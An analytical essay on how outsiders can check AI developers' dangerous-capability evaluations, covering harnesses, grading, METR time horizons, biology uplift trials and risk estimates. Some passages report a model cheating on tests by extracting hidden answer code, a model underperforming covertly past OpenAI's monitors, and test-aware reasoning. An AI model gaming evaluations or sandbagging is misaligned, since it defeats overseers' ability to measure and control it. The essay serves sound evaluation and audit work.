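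Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced which score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

OpenAI investigated because the score was surprisingly low. A developer would have much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low hacking score that fell just under a safety trigger.

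### Deciding what counts as a success

Even with the same model, tasks and harness, two teams can grade the same attempt differently, especially when the model cheats. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

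METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Another team therefore could not confirm that conclusion just by rerunning METR's tasks.

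Rerunning the test wouldn't show which of the three figures to use, either. The teams have to choose a rule beforehand, and the right rule may depend on the test's purpose. Exploiting a bug in the test software is a failure in a test of honest engineering work, but in a hacking test it is close to the skill the testers want to measure.

When no automatic check exists, testers often ask another AI model to grade the answers. In the data-leakage and fraud part of the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues compared two such judges with human graders. The judges and the human graders disagreed on whether the tested model had passed in 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges tended to be more lenient, and the human graders didn't always agree with each other. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), which ran a follow-up test on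 data leakage, also warned that opinions about a task and its context can differ. A checker who changes the judge may therefore get a different score for the same model, so the network recommends validating automated grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

The tasks may be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement coding benchmark. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

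On some tasks, correct solutions failed because the tests checked for details missing from the instructions, which lowers scores. Other tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass, which raises scores. The best models had reached 80.3% on the benchmark. If 27% to 34% of the tasks were broken, even a model that solved every sound task must have got 8 to 14 of its 80 points from broken ones.

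Faulty tasks could also determine whether the model in the invented case crosses the trigger. If 8 of the developer's 50 tasks turned out to be impossible because of a configuration error, removing them would raise the model's score from 54% to 64% (27 of 42) without any new runs. That matches the second team's score and is above the trigger. Both teams would have reproduced the 54% exactly until somebody examined the failures.

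### From results to a single number

Some scores are simple percentages, but others depend on a statistical model, and analysts can disagree about the model even when they have identical data. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the results of about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

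In March 2026, METR (2026) explained that it had found a mistake in the fitting. A penalty term made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices, with most of the attention on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes:

- Leaving out the public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
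- Altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced the estimate to 9 hours. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but with no failures on easy tasks to accommodate, the fitted curve fell more steeply.
- Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the estimates for frontier models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

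The task lengths are a weak point because people have not attempted many of the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had measured how long people took on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

Most of these alternatives stayed within the published intervals, which are very wide. METR thinks the mix of tasks creates more uncertainty than the analysis does, often a factor of two in both directions. When it computes an interval, it resamples whole families of similar tasks as well as single tasks and attempts, so that near-duplicates don't count as independent evidence.

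This is also the part of METR's work that outsiders can check most easily. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to METR's analysis code and raw data, so anyone can recalculate the published numbers or try a different curve, as Gus Hamilton did with a statistical method for studying survival times. Repeating the test itself is harder because about 85% of the tasks are private.

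### How close an outsider can get

Most of the evidence about how scores vary comes from public benchmarks such as GSM8K and Cybench, which anyone can download and run on an open model. The tests that developers use to look for dangerous capabilities are mostly private. An outsider who wants to repeat a private biology test needs the developer's cooperation, and without it has to write new tasks and accept a looser comparison. The close agreement on GSM8K depended on public questions, an open model and shared code, and a check of a dangerous-capability test may have none of these.

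| What the outsider repeats | What the outsider needs | How closely to expect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | Raw results and analysis code | Exact, if the analysis is the same; METR's correction moved some results by up to 20% |
| The grading | Transcripts, answers and grading rules | Close with an automatic check; AI judges and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks |
| The test, with the same settings | The model, tasks and harness | Within about 2 points on GSM8K after debugging; in the invented 50-task case, single runs could easily differ by 10 |
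| The test, with different prompts | The model and tasks | Within about 10 points on SQuAD2.0 |
| The test, with a different harness | The model and tasks | Possibly no agreement; 36 points apart for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort |
| The measurement, with new tasks | The model and people who can write good tasks | For METR's time horizons, often within a factor of two either way |

These figures come from different models and kinds of test, so a checker should treat them as a rough guide to the margin in step 4. It makes sense to work down the table in order, because recalculating the score and regrading the transcripts can cheaply rule out simple errors before the checker pays for new runs. ARC Prize's single run of Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, so ten repetitions would cost about $260,000.

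## Deciding whether a score shows a dangerous capability

Suppose the invented developer and the second team keep testing until they agree that the model solves 60% of the hacking tasks. That settles whether the model has reached the developer's trigger, because the trigger is a number. Most real capability thresholds are written descriptions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reprints many of them side by side. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat.

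Companies deliberately write qualitative thresholds. Microsoft defends its own by saying they offer "important flexibility" while the science is still developing. The Future of Life Institute found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's 2025 thresholds to specific tests, and noted that Anthropic prefers to argue the case for each model rather than use a fixed list of evaluations. xAI was the exception, requiring in its 2025 policy that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with the questions could check that quickly, but the figure measures how often a model refuses, and the Institute found that xAI had not tied it to any threat scenario or safeguard.

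### From a threat to a pass mark

Developers usually start with threat modeling. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts map the paths by which particular attackers could use a model to cause severe harm, then use those paths to identify the tasks and model capabilities that matter. They then need tests to stand in for those capabilities and a pass mark for each test.

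In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assumes that a main obstacle for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing and rarely write down) and troubleshooting, so it runs four question-and-answer tests of those skills. If the real obstacle were something else, such as obtaining materials, all four scores could be perfectly reproducible and still have little bearing on the threat. Three of the pass marks are set near the 80th percentile of human expert scores, and the fourth is the score experts would get if they answered each question by majority vote.

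| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model may be able to answer a question it refuses. Under that rule, Astra beat three of the four pass marks, and as a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High. Counting refusals as failures would put Astra above only two of the four on the same transcripts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, leaves out refused questions, and Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test. The choice of rule decided the result on the tacit-knowledge test but not on the virology test, where Astra was well above the pass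 mark under all three rules.

The pass marks for OpenAI's higher biological threshold, Critical, have a weaker basis because they concern help with novel threats, for which there is no obvious human score to use. OpenAI says setting these marks is difficult, and it relied largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, where the mark is 0.60. It scored below the mark on all four current tests, so OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical. OpenAI was also retiring two earlier tests. In one of them, a variable name in the test software had revealed to some versions of the model how many correct answers each question had.

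OpenAI makes all these decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. An outsider could rerun the questions, but to dispute the conclusion they would have to dispute the choice of obstacle, the pass marks and the treatment of refusals. Honest experts could disagree about each of these.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

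A model that breaks into a well-defended computer without help has demonstrated that capability. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the result could look the same if elicitation was weak, the model refused, or it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the checker's belief, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *s* the chance that the test would reveal the capability if it existed. Assume that a model without the capability never passes. After a failure, the checker should believe that the model has the capability with probability

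*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the checker starts with *p* at 50%. If the testers were thorough and *s* is 95%, a failure lowers it to about 5%. If they were hurried and *s* is 60%, a failure lowers it only to about 29%. The score is the same in both cases. Nobody measures *s* directly, so the checker has to infer it from the record of what the testers tried.

OpenAI accepts the point in general terms, describing its evaluations as a lower bound that more prompting, further training or longer runs could raise. Resources are the simplest thing to check. In one biological design task for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour tool budget and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). At the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a million tokens cost about $50, which would pay a specialist for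 less than half an hour. Only a run with a larger budget, say ten times as much, would show whether the model could have done better.

Test awareness is harder to deal with. Models sometimes reason about how testers will grade or monitor them, and OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its own results on Astra's behavior. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being caught, the company's monitors often missed the underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably, though this does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

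Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for deliberate underperformance by having a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations. As Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model that held back would be unlikely to do so every time without once mentioning it in its visible reasoning. He objected that this might be true now and stop being true when it mattered most. An outsider with the transcripts can repeat the check, but that would not answer his objection.

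Successes need checking too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the result, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on it, and found two previously unknown flaws.

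An outsider, such as a rival laboratory, can refute a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability with one well-documented success in eliciting it. To confirm the claim, the outsider has to try hard to elicit the capability and fail, and readers then have to judge how hard it tried.

### Measuring the people who use the model

An uplift trial is the more direct test of a threshold about helping novices, because such a threshold concerns people as well as models. In the trial, researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without AI models and compare how many succeed.

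*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models. Over eight weeks, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

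The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

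Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, once they had done their main analysis. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The model put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

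The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% don't rule out uplift. The team had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because their participants were often poor at getting help from the models. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

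*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure from a trial of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

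The two trials are compatible because answering questions and handling cells are different skills, but they show that the choice of test can decide the finding. A company would conclude that models help novices a great deal if it relied on question-and-answer tests, but would find a modest and uncertain benefit if it relied on the laboratory trial. The laboratory result seems closer to the threshold sentence, which concerns people who create a threat, though Astra is more than a year newer than most of the models in Hong's trial. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies might change its decision to treat Astra as High.

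An uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI's High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers instead consider how much a model adds to what is already available, which could include competitors' models. That could lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", because each release adds little to the last one.

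Repeating such a trial for every new model is close to impossible. Participants in Hong's trial attended 37 sessions each on average, or about 22,600 hours of laboratory time in total. GPT-5 came out on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and the team gave participants access to both, so the AI group did not use the same models throughout. The team published in February 2026, six months after the last session. Settling the question would also take a bigger trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the usual formula gives about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 1.4 times. A checker could not use the same people again, because after eight weeks they are no longer novices.

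### OpenAI's two statements about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. On September 1, more than three weeks after these safeguards began, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

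Anthropic had done something similar in 2025. According to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. This approach accounts for the asymmetry of evidence, because a developer that had to wait for proof could keep testing weakly and never find any. Outsiders can't rerun a test to confirm a company's doubt, but they can check whether the promised safeguards started. They also have less reason to suspect the doubt, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. They need to scrutinize the opposite claim, that a company has ruled the capability out.

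A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack widely used software and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

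Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This arguably falls short of the threshold as written, since OpenAI's experts reported success against two hardened targets, and two is not obviously "many". OpenAI's testers also had advantages that Irregular's may have lacked. They gave Astra web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work, whereas Irregular tested without public internet access. Because a success is stronger evidence than a failure, I would give the browser and operating-system results more weight than Irregular's failures. OpenAI still has to judge what counts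 as "many", and if it misjudged here, it erred on the side of caution.

An outsider could check parts of this. The public benchmarks are available, but OpenAI's published scores come from a version with special access for security work, which a rival would not normally have. OpenAI is withholding the names of the products Astra broke into until their makers can fix them. Those makers have the reports and could confirm that the flaws are real and were previously unknown, but they would need the full transcripts to confirm that Astra worked without human guidance.

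### Anthropic's line between known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the third-party notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential, and deploy them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it also treated as CB-1, with the same protections as Opus 5.

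The CB-1 finding is easier to accept, because it commits Anthropic to safeguards and few people have a motive to dispute it. An outsider would want to check the negative finding on CB-2. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it called its own finding that the model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

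Those two statements are compatible only because of how Anthropic words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a tracker's summary of the change, CB-2 used to centre on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Critics could reasonably call it a higher threshold, since a model that gives significant help to a well-resourced team comes much closer to meeting the old description than the new one. Rerunning a test would not reveal this change, so a checker has to compare versions of the policy as well as scores.

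*Section 2*, from the same set of notes as *CB Threat Models*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, partly because the company's strongest models now get near-perfect scores on many of the tests. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, but this finding depended heavily on a few experts' judgments of the model's ideas and advice. Only three of those experts assessed its help with chemical weapons.

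An auditor could give the same transcripts to a new panel of experts, without telling them the first panel's verdict, and see whether the new panel reached the same one. That would catch a panel whose judgment was unusual, but it would not show whether the first experts had asked the model the right questions. The new panel would need to work with a version of the model without safeguards to test that. No responsible laboratory could run the direct test, a trial in which specialists try to develop a novel weapon with and without the model.

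## Checking a risk estimate link by link

When nobody can run the direct test, a developer can still estimate harm by multiplying the steps that lead to it. Suppose the invented developer wants to know how much extra damage criminals will do each year by using its model to hack companies. It might write its risk model as

*R* = *N* × *u* × Δ*p* × *H*

Here *N* is the number of hostile groups, each making one serious attempt a year, and *u* is the share of them that use the model. Δ*p* is the uplift in an attempt's chance of success, and *H* is the damage from a successful attack. The developer's invented figures are 20 groups, 30%, 1 percentage point and $5 billion. Six groups would use the model, adding 0.06 successful attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. At $5 billion each, that comes to $300 million a year.

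The formula also implicitly assumes that each group makes one attempt a year. If each made five, the estimate would be $1.5 billion with the same four published figures.

### How the errors combine

Suppose the developer admits that each factor could be three times too high or too low. The number of groups might be from about 7 to 60, and the damage per attack from $1.7 billion to $15 billion. If the four errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel out. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Four threefold errors therefore make a ninefold error, because 3 raised to the power √4 is 9. If all four errors are in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

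| Errors in the four factors (invented case) | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $33 million | $2.7 billion |
| Half correlated | $9 million | $9.7 billion |
| All in the same direction | $3.7 million | $24.3 billion |

Independence is hard to defend when one team estimates every link. An analyst who thinks criminals are resourceful will probably choose high figures for how many there are, how much they use AI and how often they succeed. The middle row is a more cautious starting point for an auditor, unless different people using different sources supplied the four figures.

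The developer also has to specify whether $300 million is the middle of the range or the average. The average is higher because the high outcomes are so much larger than the low ones. If each threefold range covers 90% of the possibilities and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a middle value of $300 million goes with an average of about $730 million. A trigger set at $500 million a year would be met by the average but not by the middle value.

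### Who holds the evidence

| Link | Main evidence | Who holds it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hostile groups | Arrests, foiled plots, groups under surveillance | Intelligence services, police, security firms | Ask how the developer counted; get a second count |
| Share that use the model | Account records, detected misuse | The developer, for its own service | Inspect the records; recalculate with a share of 100% |
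| Added chance of success | Uplift trials, capability evaluations, expert judgment | The developer, government institutes, researchers | Read the trial, rerun the tests, ask a second panel |
| Harm per success | Past losses, insurance claims, recovery costs | Victims, insurers, governments | Compare with past incidents; substitute a worse one |

Public records can badly undercount hostile groups. Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, gives an example in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the public figure. A rival laboratory has no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth, but a regulator might be able to ask an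 intelligence service whether the developer's figure is plausible and publish only the answer.

The developer knows most about the second link, but its records cover only its own service and only the misuse it detects. If thieves copied the model, the developer would have no records of how they used it. Researchers often avoid estimating this link. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities. In the invented case, that assumption would replace 30% with 100% and raise the estimate to $1 billion. Safeguards against misuse have most of their effect on this link, so a developer's claim of a low share depends on its safeguards, and an auditor has to test them.

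Outsiders can use the scores and trials already described to check the added chance of success, though the same difficulties apply. The quality of the evidence on harm varies by subject. Righetti rates it as good for epidemics, because historians and epidemiologists have studied natural ones closely. It is worse for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues point out that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, ransom payments vary widely from year to year, and different sources report very different values for the same statistic.

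### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Where data are missing, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgments into numbers. Usually, each expert gives an estimate privately, the group discusses the reasons, and each expert then gives a revised estimate. The organisers combine the results mathematically instead of asking for a consensus.

SaferAI, a research group, tried this on one step of a cyberattack, creating and deploying malware, in Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The organisers told experts to assume that criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from forecasters in another study. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and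 a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve nothing harder than that task.

The pilot's overall estimate was 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The other five had worked in two separate groups. On the hardest task, the three experts from one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two from the other both gave 38%. The first group thought a model able to solve such tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought contest puzzles were a poor guide to real attacks, which require solving many connected problems at once.

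The average of those five answers would be about 58%, which none of the experts believed. The published table gives each expert's first and second estimates and many of their reasons, so a checker can see that the experts disagreed about what a hacking test measures. One expert in the lower group wrote that the discussion had changed how they judged the last task. Agreement within each group is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had never spoken to each other.

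SaferAI's larger study covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates risk from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplied the chances of completing each step. They first estimated the risk without useful AI from incident data, case studies and expert review, then asked how each factor would change as AI systems solved harder benchmark tasks.

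The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists and had one human expert look for implausible values. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values, repeating this many times. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert preserves that expert's tendency to estimate high or low, which averaging each factor across experts would hide.

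In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated damage. The team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so this share doesn't represent attack scenarios in general. In the other two of the nine, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead or slow down these attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which lowers an average that depends on rare, very large losses. Some of the fall may therefore come from the method.

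Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When all the factors were multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as high. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It also found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on just one of them would not make the total reliable.

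### Estimates of epidemic risk

Righetti's model covers one scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, releases an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He compares the present with a future in which AI systems let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory and also help them plan an attack. The model has separate columns for biologists with laboratory PhDs, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. The middle column looks like this:

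| Factor, for science and engineering graduates | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the degree and enough money | High | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Low | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | Medium | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | Low | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
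| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Low | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | High | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

With all three kinds of attacker included, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The baseline range extends roughly eightfold above and below the estimate, close to the ninefold range in the invented case.

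Because he publishes the factors and an online calculator, outsiders can check this model more thoroughly than most. Multiplying the central figures by hand gives about 0.17% for the baseline and 1.4% with AI help, reasonably close to his simulated results. He assumes that graduates become twice as likely to try once AI can help them, and he assumes the same for people without such degrees. Without that doubling, the 1.4% falls to about 0.8%. The assumption is plausible, since people may be more willing to try something they expect to succeed at, but no capability evaluation measures it.

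Reading the report closely also turns up mistakes that recalculation alone would miss. Its summary table labels the third factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the main text gives similar numbers as success rates. Taking the label literally would raise the result with AI help to about 2.4%, further from the published figure, so the label is probably reversed. The text also gives two success rates for graduates, 26% and 50%. The ranges are wide enough that these problems don't overturn the conclusion, but a regulator comparing the estimate with a fixed limit would need to know which number the model used.

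Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The experts' median was 0.1% and the superforecasters' was 0.6%. Both are close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers were assessing his model rather than building their own, so their agreement is only weak evidence that he left nothing out.

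Righetti's inputs also drew on a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, which published its own results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Righetti's estimate and this one don't independently confirm each other, because they rely on some of the same people.

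A later survey by the same institute tested how well such people judge one of the links. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists did worst, predicting 40% and 30%, while superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%. The groups were small, though, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covered 38 questions on several kinds of risk, found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a panel of virologists is the best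 source for a question about novices.

The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Correcting a large error in one link therefore lowered the median only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

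That is less surprising given that the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents, which have nothing to do with novices using AI. Even when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so it is unclear how much of the convergence came from evidence.

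### Disputes about facts and disputes about definitions

Suppose a rival laboratory builds its own model of the invented developer's hacking risk, with 60 groups, a 10% share, half a percentage point of uplift and $10 billion per attack. Its total is also $300 million, but its figure for every link differs from the developer's by a factor of two or three.

The two teams may agree about the world but define their terms differently. If the rival counted small gangs that the developer ignored, both could believe that the same six groups use the model. If the rival counted an attack as successful only when it shut down a whole company, it would expect fewer successes and more damage from each. An auditor can check this by asking both teams to apply their definitions to the same list of past attacks. If the answers then match, the dispute was about definitions.

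A factual dispute would remain after that exercise. If a security agency had evidence that 18 groups, not six, were using the model, the estimate would triple to $900 million under either set of definitions. Settling the dispute would require examining the agency's evidence, which the developer might never be allowed to see.

Some disputes in the SaferAI pilot came from gaps in the scenario. Experts asked how strong the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve a task once or every time. The organisers could have specified all this before the first estimate. One group gave 70% or more and another gave 38% because they disagreed about whether success in hacking contests carries over to real attacks. A more detailed scenario would not have settled that, but an uplift study with realistic attacks could provide evidence.

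Published estimates of epidemic risk are also hard to compare because they define the event differently. Righetti's 0.15% covers deliberate attacks by very small groups that kill more than 10,000 people. The 0.3% from the institute's experts covers any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The second figure is twice the first, but it covers more causes and a narrower range of death tolls, so the difference doesn't show that one team is more worried.

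Converting deaths into money requires a value judgment. Righetti equates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy. That is roughly $8 million per death. Someone who valued a life at $4 million would halve the damage estimate without disputing any fact about viruses, terrorists or AI. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, but a regulator could by setting one value for everyone.

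### What a capability threshold leaves unstated

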